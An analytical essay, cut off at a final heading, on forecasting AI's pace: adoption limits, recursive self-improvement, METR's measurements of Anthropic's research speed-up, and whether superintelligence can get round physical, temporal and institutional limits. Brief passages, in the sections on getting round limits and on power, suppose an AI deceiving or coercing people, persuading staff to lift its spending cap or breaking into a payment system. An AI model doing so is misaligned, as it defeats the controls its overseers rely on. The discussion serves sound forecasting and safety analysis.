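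This kind of limit weakens as AI improves, unlike an organisation's habits. The hospital would still need proof, though. To show with 95 percent confidence that extra misses occur in fewer than one in 50,000 scans, someone would have to check about 150,000 scans and find none. That could take a large hospital group less than a year, plus the time it takes for missed cancers to show up.

If a rule requires a radiologist to sign every report, better AI can speed up the radiologist's reading but can't eliminate it, so hospitals can gain only from faster reading until lawmakers change the rule. Laws can also speed up adoption. If a law made developers pay for their systems' errors, for example, hospitals would have less to fear from buying them, though developers might raise prices or withdraw from medicine. Narayanan's slides state more generally that regulation can either spur or inhibit diffusion.

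### Competition

In less regulated markets, competition pushes firms to adopt AI before they feel ready. For example, ten translation agencies might each charge $100 for a document that costs them $95 to produce. One uses AI to cut its cost to $50 and lowers its price to $80. The other nine lose money if they match that price with their old methods and lose customers if they don't, so they adopt AI too. As they compete, the price falls towards $50. The first agency's large profit lasts only until the others catch up, and most of the benefit goes to customers.

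Firms can keep more of a productivity gain where there is less competition. Fiszbein and colleagues found that electricity raised productivity both in places and industries with large firms and in those with small ones. Output and employment both grew where firms were small, but employment did not grow where they were large. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that large firms used cheaper energy to widen their profit margins instead of producing much more.

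Competition can also replace firms that refuse to change, though this takes time. If new companies built around AI have 5 percent of a market that isn't growing, and their sales rise by 30 percent a year, they will take almost nine years to reach half the market. They could grow much faster in software, where an extra customer costs little to serve, than in construction, where each one needs another building.

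Rivalry among AI developers limits how far any one of them can get ahead. In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that no single project was likely to outrun the rest of the world, because competitors copy, buy and build on each other's advances. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly wrote in 2026 that other countries can match the most advanced AI within months, since its core techniques are well known and it has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They used this to argue against trying to keep dangerous AI in a few hands. However, this copying also gives more people the means to do harm.

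A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. A rival six months behind has about 71 percent of the leader's capability if the best system's capability doubles every year, but less than 2 percent if it doubles every month. Hanson's argument is therefore strong if capability doubles yearly and much weaker if it doubles monthly. AI companies could reach the monthly pace only if AI greatly accelerated their research.

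## Automated AI research: a mechanism for sudden change

If a new AI model helps its developer build a better one, and the better one helps more, progress could speed up enormously inside the company before much changes outside it. The case for sudden change rests mainly on this feedback loop. Because the loop is a proposed mechanism with separate steps, researchers can try to measure each one.

### From Good to Yudkowsky

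In 1965 Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

His conclusion needs a further premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers later called the *proportionality thesis*. It holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, capability after 25 generations is about 11 times its starting level and still rising. If each percentage gain is instead nine tenths of the last (10 percent, 9 percent, 8.1 percent and so on), capability never reaches 2.7 times its starting level.

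*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares this difference to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one. Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in steps, and each time the neutron count rose and levelled off. Before the last step, Fermi predicted that the count would keep climbing, and it doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. Someone who relied only on the earlier readings would have expected it to level off again.

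Each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones that day. Growth was slow only because a small share of neutrons emerge after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had reached that average alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky meant the reactor as an illustration and acknowledged that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium.

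He described three possible outcomes for AI. Returns could shrink so fast that self-improvement stalls, they could be just large enough for steady growth, as in the world economy, or they could be large enough for an explosion. He considered an explosion plausible because people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could do the equivalent.

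The historical evidence Yudkowsky collected was mixed. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power to keep raising its rating by the same amount. But better software helped so much that a later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue while using a fifth of the computing power. He concluded that researchers should model what causes progress instead of picking the historical curve they find most similar to AI.

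### The growth equation

Economists have a standard model for this, adapted from research on economic growth. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, meaning how much a company can get from a given amount of computing power, and R for research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the returns to effort and is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes software improve 1.52 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of software quality makes further progress 1.32 times as hard.

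If AI can do all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. With the values above, λ−β is 0.2. Each doubling of A makes growth 1.52/1.32 = 1.15 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If β is 0.8 instead, λ−β is −0.2, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before.

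| λ−β | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 42 months | 20 years |

In the first case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 93 months (12/(1 − 0.87)). The equation must break down before then, since software quality can't become infinite. Growth is continuous throughout, but the first thousandfold increase in software quality takes almost six years and the next takes only about a year and a half.

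λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier to estimate. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must be just offsetting the rising difficulty, so λ/β equals the logarithmic growth rate of software quality divided by that of effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated that software quality and research effort had each roughly tripled every year, which gives a ratio of about 1, on the border between speeding up and slowing down.

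The estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the American economy corresponds to a ratio of only 0.32, so research on AI software seems to have had unusually high returns. But the rate at which AI software improves isn't known precisely. Estimates in the studies that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. If research effort triples every year, those rates give ratios of 0.37 and 2.1, which lie on opposite sides of the border.

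### Experiments and computing power

The equation so far includes only the thinking that goes into AI research. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and better software does not give a company more chips. If the number of AI researchers rises a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily careful thinking can replace experiments.

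Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what runaway growth would require if a company's chips stayed fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, growth runs away when λ exceeds β, as before. If it is exactly 1, λ multiplied by the share of research spending that pays for thinking must exceed β. If that share is 55 percent, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the product is only 0.33, so each doubling takes 1.05 times as long as the last. Growth therefore slows down, though with the same λ and β it would have run away if the elasticity were above 1.

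If the elasticity is below 1, scarce experiments limit research effort no matter how much thinking AI adds, just as slow tasks limit an economy's output. Runaway growth would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The elasticity estimate uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing power can easily replace researchers, the companies should have shifted strongly towards it.

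Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to the same data. The first measures experiments by the raw computing power available for research and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that thinking can easily replace computing power. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

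The results differ because the largest AI models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. If the price of computing power halves while the largest AI model comes to need ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. In the first model, companies spent more on computing power as it got cheaper, which suggests that it replaces labour well. In the second, they kept paying for full-size experiments as these got more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without them.

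Which model is closer to the truth depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If researchers can trust tests that use a thousandth of the compute of a full-size test, they can run a thousand of them with the same compute. AI would ease the bottleneck if it could predict full-size results from small tests better than people do.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used to train models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, nine times as much as final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by a constant factor, the elasticities would not be affected. But Whitfill and Wu point out that the second model could be badly wrong if the ratio changed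 over the years.

Some improved algorithms may also work well only in very large models, so automated researchers could discover excellent methods and still have to wait for enough chips to use them. Better models can bring in revenue that pays for more chips, but this second loop is slower because it requires building factories and data centres. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

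### How strong the loop is now

AI does not yet do all the research at any company, so better software increases research effort less than the simple equation assumes. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much less. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling either a model's training compute or the efficiency of its software typically adds about 4.5 points, so each extra point takes a little over 15 percent more compute or efficiency.

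If λ/β is 1, making software 15 percent better takes about 15 percent more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain an acceleration by itself only if each extra point of capability makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Opus 4.7, so by this standard, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise the company's research productivity by at least 15 percent.

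Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not found a clear benefit from AI in engineering. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software quality would raise research effort by nearly half, whereas in the simple equation effort would double.

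The true figure may well be lower than 9 percent, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But that figure is an average over more than a year. If the whole gain came with the last eight points, each of those points was worth 19 percent. The threshold is uncertain too. If software has been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably isn't strong enough yet but seems to be strengthening.

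An acceleration could also end soon after it begins. If AI learns to improve only some of the calculations used in training a model, the others soon limit the gain, as in Amdahl's law. And if a program already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations *growth spurts* and expect them particularly where a computer can easily check the result.

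One of the earliest examples of AI improving its own training had a small effect. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found a better algorithm that cut the training time of a language model by 1 percent. Halving the time would take about 70 improvements of that size.

### Do harder ideas stop the loop?

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth. He thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence and that the best-known philosophical defences, by Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, do not provide it. He also argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process, and that large increases in computing power may add only a little intelligence.

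Computer chips are a well-known example of ideas getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that doubling chip density took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But density rose roughly a millionfold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, density grew almost five times as much as research effort, so λ/β was almost 5. If chips had done the research themselves, and research effort had grown as fast as density, progress would have kept accelerating. Rising difficulty alone therefore doesn't show that the feedback loop must die out.

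Chips did not replace their designers nearly that fast, which makes Thorstad's point about computing power and intelligence more important. A processor with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much research, and the same may be true of AI software. If a company runs twice as many copies of a model that cannot tell promising ideas from poor ones, it may just get more poor ideas. The measurements of how much each capability point helps researchers are direct evidence on this question, and Thorstad's demand for evidence is a good reason to rely on them more than on Good's argument.

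The Epoch Capabilities Index supports Naam, Garicano and Imas's point that each further gain in AI takes more resources than the last. The index has risen by similar amounts with each doubling of training compute, across many orders of magnitude. Companies therefore have to keep multiplying their inputs to make steady progress, and training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

If budgets stop growing that fast, progress will slow unless AI makes up the difference. The rising cost doesn't rule this out. A company that pays 15 percent more for each successive point can keep going indefinitely if each point also makes its research 15 percent more productive. The disagreement with people who expect an acceleration is therefore about how much each point raises research productivity, and only measurements inside AI companies can settle it.

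### What companies have measured

Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents, The Decoder reported. The company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. To estimate the real gain, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that if researchers spent half their time on coding and AI helped with nothing else, eight times as much code would multiply their output by the square root of eight, or about 2.83.

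Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also writes longer programs to do the same job, the figure could be about 2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Progress also depends on computing power. If computing power accounts for 45 percent of progress, making researchers 2.5 times as productive makes progress only about 1.65 times as fast.

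The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed Anthropic's researchers about 15 times. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

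METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up but considered this very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Suppose the index depends only on training compute and software efficiency, which had been growing 4.5-fold and threefold a year. For the index to rise twice as fast without faster growth in compute, software efficiency would have to grow about 40-fold a year. Either Anthropic achieved something close to that, or the scores rose partly for other reasons, such as training that concentrated on the kinds of skill the tests measure.

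METR similarly cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to check. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The smaller increase could mean that tests had understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

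In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model reported far larger gains, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence. Even if computing power accounts for 45 percent of progress, a real twelvefold gain across all research work should have made progress almost four times as fast. The gap between this and the actual speedup suggests that staff overestimated the benefit, or that AI helped most with work that was not limiting the company's progress.

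Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also said METR had found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR nevertheless thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

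A doubled pace does not by itself show that the loop can sustain an acceleration. If AI assistants made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped improving, progress would speed up once, and rising difficulty would slow it again unless staff and computing power kept growing. The acceleration lasts only if each new model adds enough further help to outweigh the rising difficulty. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study and it was not confident in this conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation from these findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the help from each model will keep growing.

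Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

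Yet in an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been referring to newer models, or using the term broadly to include any help from AI. He gave no measurement, so the October figures remain the better evidence about the company. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's results could both be accurate if Anthropic relies more on AI in its research, or if the companies' indexes test different skills. At the least, Google DeepMind's experience shows that AI can write most of a company's code without visibly changing the pace of its progress.

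Public tests had shown an earlier acceleration that probably had another cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The best description was a jump when developers introduced reasoning models in 2024, after which those models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

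At that time AI contributed little to AI research. Human researchers had found a better way to train models and let them do more computing before they answered. A sharp acceleration therefore does not prove that AI is improving itself. METR's comparison is also harder to interpret, because its baseline period began before reasoning models appeared, and their spread may explain some of the later speed.

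### From mathematics and code to other skills

The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers have not trained models for such conditions. However, WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too few to detect a modest change.

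Patel's comparison of AI research to mathematics fits some parts of the work better than others. If an AI rewrites a program to make it faster, a computer can measure the result almost as easily as it can check a proof. But a company has to pay for a large training run to find out whether a new model design works at full size.

Test results also vary by task. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Models are getting better at judging what to try next. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models.

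Hanson argues that gains in mathematics and code need not carry over to other kinds of work. To describe how this could happen, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from *broad* ones, which affect the economy. The loop in which AI improves AI software requires only narrow capabilities. Software could therefore improve faster and faster while AI improved only slowly at running a business or caring for a patient, perhaps because developers lacked good data on those tasks.

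So Patel and Hanson could both be right, with AI research accelerating dramatically while most other work changes at its usual pace. But Hanson's point would also apply to AI research, and the loop would be weaker, if that research needed broad abilities such as choosing which problems matter or recognising that a successful test is misleading. AI that was superhuman at optimisation but poor at these things would soon run out of improvements that optimisation can find.

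Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress. While trying to raise a test score, an AI might discover an algorithm that learns new tasks from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Either could help with work where data are scarce, though such a system might still be unable to overcome limits outside the laboratory.

Tests of skills that developers have not trained for, and that a computer cannot easily mark, would help to show whether Hanson is right. If he is, scores on those tests should keep rising at roughly the old rate even while scores in mathematics and code accelerate. If scores on those tests accelerate too, AI research is producing improvements that extend to skills developers have not trained for.

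## Whether a more capable system can get round known limits

If AI research speeds up and the gains spread to most other skills, AI systems could become far more capable than any people have seen. The AI Futures Project expects such systems to make today's calculations of what AI cannot do irrelevant. Greater capability can't change what follows from a calculation's premises, but it could make one of those premises false.

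Suppose an hourly ferry across a river limits how many people can work at a factory. The owner could replace this scarce input with a bridge, or reorganise the work, for example by moving the offices to the town's side. If a safety rule keeps the ferry slow, the owner could also try to get the rule changed.

### Which routes are open

| Limit | Replace the scarce input | Reorganise the work | Change the rule |
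|---|---|---|---|
| Physical law | Often, with another material or design | Often, with fewer steps or shorter distances | Never |
| Waiting time | If an earlier sign, a simulation or old records predict the result | If the steps do not depend on each other | Only if a rule imposes the wait |
| Human consent | Sometimes, for example with laboratory tissue in place of volunteers | Sometimes, by asking other people | By persuasion, payment or force |
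| Regulation | Sometimes, with a product the rule does not cover | Sometimes, by moving to another country | Yes, but usually slowly |

Light takes about 0.11 seconds to travel from London to Sydney and back, so nobody in London can get an answer from a computer in Sydney faster than that. But a company that keeps a copy of the data in London can answer almost at once without breaking the physical limit, because the request no longer has to travel to Sydney.

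A better method can get round some mathematical limits. A computer that checks a billion routes a second needs about two years to compare every round trip through 20 cities, and about ten million years for 25 cities. Yet good programs find the shortest route through thousands of cities, because they can rule out most routes without checking each one.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists limits that would bind even a superintelligence, including physics, the time needed for experiments and construction, incomplete knowledge, and the limits of computation and logic. But the report notes that it is hard to tell from this list whether such a system could, for example, cure ageing. The limits that nobody can change are mostly too general to settle such questions.

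Waiting is harder to avoid. A forester who wants to know how a wood changes over 30 years can measure woods of different ages today and have an answer within a season, provided the woods differ mainly in age. This doesn't work for a new variety of tree, because no 30-year-old examples exist. Similarly, AI may learn a great deal from old medical records, but those records contain no data on patients taking drugs invented later.

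Getting round a limit may also require a concept that nobody has thought of. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. If AI has to find new concepts by testing them against the physical world, its progress will depend partly on the speed of experiments.

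Persuasion can affect whether people consent. In the experiments with debaters, AI changed opinions more than people did, but most of the effect faded within months. This suggests AI could more easily win a single vote on a new data centre than keep patients coming to a clinic for four years. A system might also deceive or force people. Forecasts of AI's dangers have to include that possibility, but forecasts of its benefits should not rely on it.

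Changing a regulation can take years. Suppose a trial takes four years, and a new rule would cut this to one year but needs five years to pass. A drug ready now would finish its trial in year four under the old rule, but in year six if its maker waited for the new one. A drug ready in year three would finish a year sooner by waiting. The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up such changes by influencing officials, and describes this as another possible feedback loop. But political pressure can also produce stricter rules. Genewein and colleagues list a deliberate slowdown, perhaps after an accident, as one thing that could hold back AI, though they note that international competition could override it.

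Sceptics tend to emphasise how many limits there are, while forecasters of rapid change emphasise how many ways there are round them. A project might face five limits, with three possible routes round each, where every route has an independent 30 percent chance of working. The chance of getting round any one limit is then 66 percent, but the chance of getting round all five is only 12 percent. If a more capable system raises each route's chance to 60 percent, the chance of getting round all five rises to 72 percent, though it is zero if any limit has no way round it. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a moderate disagreement about each route can produce a large disagreement about the outcome.

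### The chess argument

People who doubt that AI could get round a limit often ask how it would. A common reply is that nobody can know, because the system would be cleverer than the person asking. Yudkowsky gives the classic version of this argument in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences. He cannot predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and would make the same guesses about a lesser grandmaster's moves. But because he believes that Kasparov is the better player, he expects Kasparov to win.

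A much weaker chess player can be almost sure of losing without knowing how it will happen. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent of the available points, with a draw counting as half a win. A player rated 800 points above should score about 99 percent.

In an online discussion of the essay, *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a commenter objects that people can also predict that about half of many coin tosses will be heads, even though they can't predict any single toss. A coin isn't intelligent, so this kind of prediction isn't special to intelligence. Confidence about the coins comes from knowing that each toss is fair and independent, while confidence about chess comes from the results of earlier games. Nobody has a comparable record of superhuman systems trying to cure diseases or change laws.

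Chess also makes it unusually easy for skill to prevail, because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and the result is known as soon as the game ends. Hidden information alone would not stop programs from beating people, since they have beaten leading professionals at poker, but those programs had practised on enormous numbers of hands under fixed rules. If it took four years to learn who had won each game of chess, AlphaZero could not have become superhuman within hours. Even in chess, skill cannot save some positions, and Kasparov would lose to any competent amateur if he had only his king left against a king and queen.

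The argument from chess also assumes an opponent who can be outplayed. A regulator may give in to a better argument, but a researcher who has to wait for bones to break can't shorten the wait by being clever. Chess is therefore a better guide to limits that people impose than to physical laws and waiting times. Even then, people can do things that a chess player can't: refuse to play, ask for more time or change the rules when they start to lose.

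### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate pays too much attention to intelligence. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they argue that what matters is *power*, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have far more power than their Stone Age ancestors, largely because of technology and organisation rather than better brains. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can measure intelligence on a single scale across species. The Technium, a technology blog, makes a similar point about the difficulty of ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence.

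The AI Futures Project answers with a satirical 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the usual objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a person. One of its arguments is that "larger" has no clear meaning, because a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide could be compared with a human by height, weight or volume. But a jumbo jet is larger than a person by any sensible measure. The AI Futures Project thinks intelligence is similar: Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

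This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is a meaningless idea, but it doesn't address the point about power. A jumbo jet is much larger than a person, yet it needs a long runway to land, and making it larger would not help.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI systems' power do and should lie outside the systems. They also argue that a system's effects depend greatly on the environment people design for it. For example, if a company lets an AI agent spend up to $100 without approval, that limit stays the same even if the agent becomes ten times better at programming.

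A capable agent might still persuade an employee to raise the limit, or break into the payment system. The AI Futures Project compares ordinary controls to a good password, which stops most thieves but not a determined intelligence service. No amount of self-improvement would let a system escape physical laws or unavoidable delays, but a spending limit or a licensing rule holds only while people are able and willing to enforce it. A company may not stay willing for long once its rivals have dropped such a rule.

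Still, someone who expects AI to remove a limit should explain how. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who expect advanced AI to dissolve human institutions like an "alkahest", the universal solvent that alchemists hoped to find. The criticism is fair when a forecaster says only that superintelligence will cut red tape, without describing which officials would act differently and why.

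If tools count as part of human power, people could match a superintelligence by building one, a problem that also arises in forecasting. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. This defines superintelligence by ability without assuming that all limits disappear. But if the experts' ten-year project includes a four-year trial, a system that also has to run the trial cannot finish ten times faster.

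### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose someone works through all these limits and concludes that the chance of explosive change is 1 in 1,000. That figure assumes that the argument is correct. *Model error* is the chance that it isn't. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a basic rule of probability to take this into account:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

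Here X is the event, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". If a premise has a 5 percent chance of being false, and explosive change would have a 20 percent chance in that case, the total is 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05, or about 1.1 percent. This is 11 times the original estimate of 0.1 percent, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the possible flaw. If the original estimate had been one in a billion, the total would still be about 1 percent.

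Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. In the weak-links argument about economic growth, the theory is that scarce tasks hold back output. The model includes the elasticity of 0.3 and the share of tasks that AI can do, and the calculation is the arithmetic. Small chances of error also add up over a long argument. A safety analysis for a particle accelerator took about 30 steps to put the chance of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it estimated.

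A second, independent argument makes a conclusion much more reliable. If two arguments each put the chance of explosive change at 1 in 1,000, and each has a 5 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25 percent. The overall chance of explosive change then falls from 1.1 percent to about 0.15 percent. But the arguments against explosive change are not fully independent. Growth models, adoption studies and the timetables of drug trials all rely on evidence from a world in which people do most of the work, so a single false premise could undermine several of them.

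The result also depends heavily on the 20 percent chance of explosive change if a premise is false, which is the hardest number to justify. If that chance is only 2 percent, the total is about 0.2 percent.

Possible model error is also a reason to doubt confident extrapolation. If a forecaster extends current trends and puts the chance of explosive change at 95 percent, a 30 percent chance that one of the trends will break lowers the estimate to 68 percent, assuming explosive change would still have a 5 percent chance after a break. Moderate estimates hardly change. With the figures from the first example, a 5 percent chance that the model is wrong and a 20 percent chance of the outcome if it is, an estimate of 10 percent becomes 10.5 percent. The correction therefore mainly argues against near-certainty in either direction.

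The formula could also make almost any wild claim seem credible. Someone could use the same figures to conclude that time travel has a 1 percent chance of happening by 2030. Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that nobody can completely rule out destroying the world by dropping a pencil. They reply that there is no plausible mechanism for this, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. The probability used for the case where the argument fails therefore needs its own justification. Automated AI research is at least a candidate mechanism for explosive change, and researchers have measured parts of it. Time travel by 2030 has no comparable mechanism.

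### What would count against each view

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is hard to refute. They wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that many readers find the thesis almost tautological, and they decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, notes that Narayanan seems to expect company heads to hand most big decisions to AI, and asks in what sense that would be normal. The AI Futures Project's view has a similar weakness, because whenever an AI fails to get round a limit, defenders of the view can reply that the AI was not yet capable enough.

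The two groups came closest to agreeing on a test in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups agreed that if developers build and deploy such AI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for the development of strong AGI.

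The arrival of strong AGI by 2035 would be much stronger evidence about which of the two views is right than its failure to arrive. Suppose an observer thinks the views equally likely, and that strong AGI has a 60 percent chance of arriving by then under the first view and a 5 percent chance under the second. The observer's confidence in the first view should rise from 50 to 92 percent if strong AGI arrives, but fall only to 30 percent if it doesn't.

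Few tests could settle the matter sooner. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. According to Asterisk, both groups thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight in 2029. A record benchmark score or a failure at a simple task is therefore poor evidence for either side. Both groups also agreed that AI would probably not be discovering new science independently by early 2029, but the mathematical results of 2026 have already put that in doubt.

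Better evidence would come from how firms change after AI becomes good enough for a particular kind of work. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that they planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system for when AI reaches that point. If agents became reliable at accounting, for example, and most firms had reorganised around them two years later, that would be evidence against slow adaptation. Little change after five years would be evidence against the idea that greater capability overcomes such obstacles.

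The share of work hours in which AI assists is a useful measure for the economy as a whole. It was 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If it doubled every year, it would reach half of all work hours by mid-2029, which would be hard to reconcile with a process that takes decades. The AI Futures Project's account would be similarly hard to defend if AI were still improving at its old pace several years after companies had fully automated AI research.

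### Acting before the answer is known

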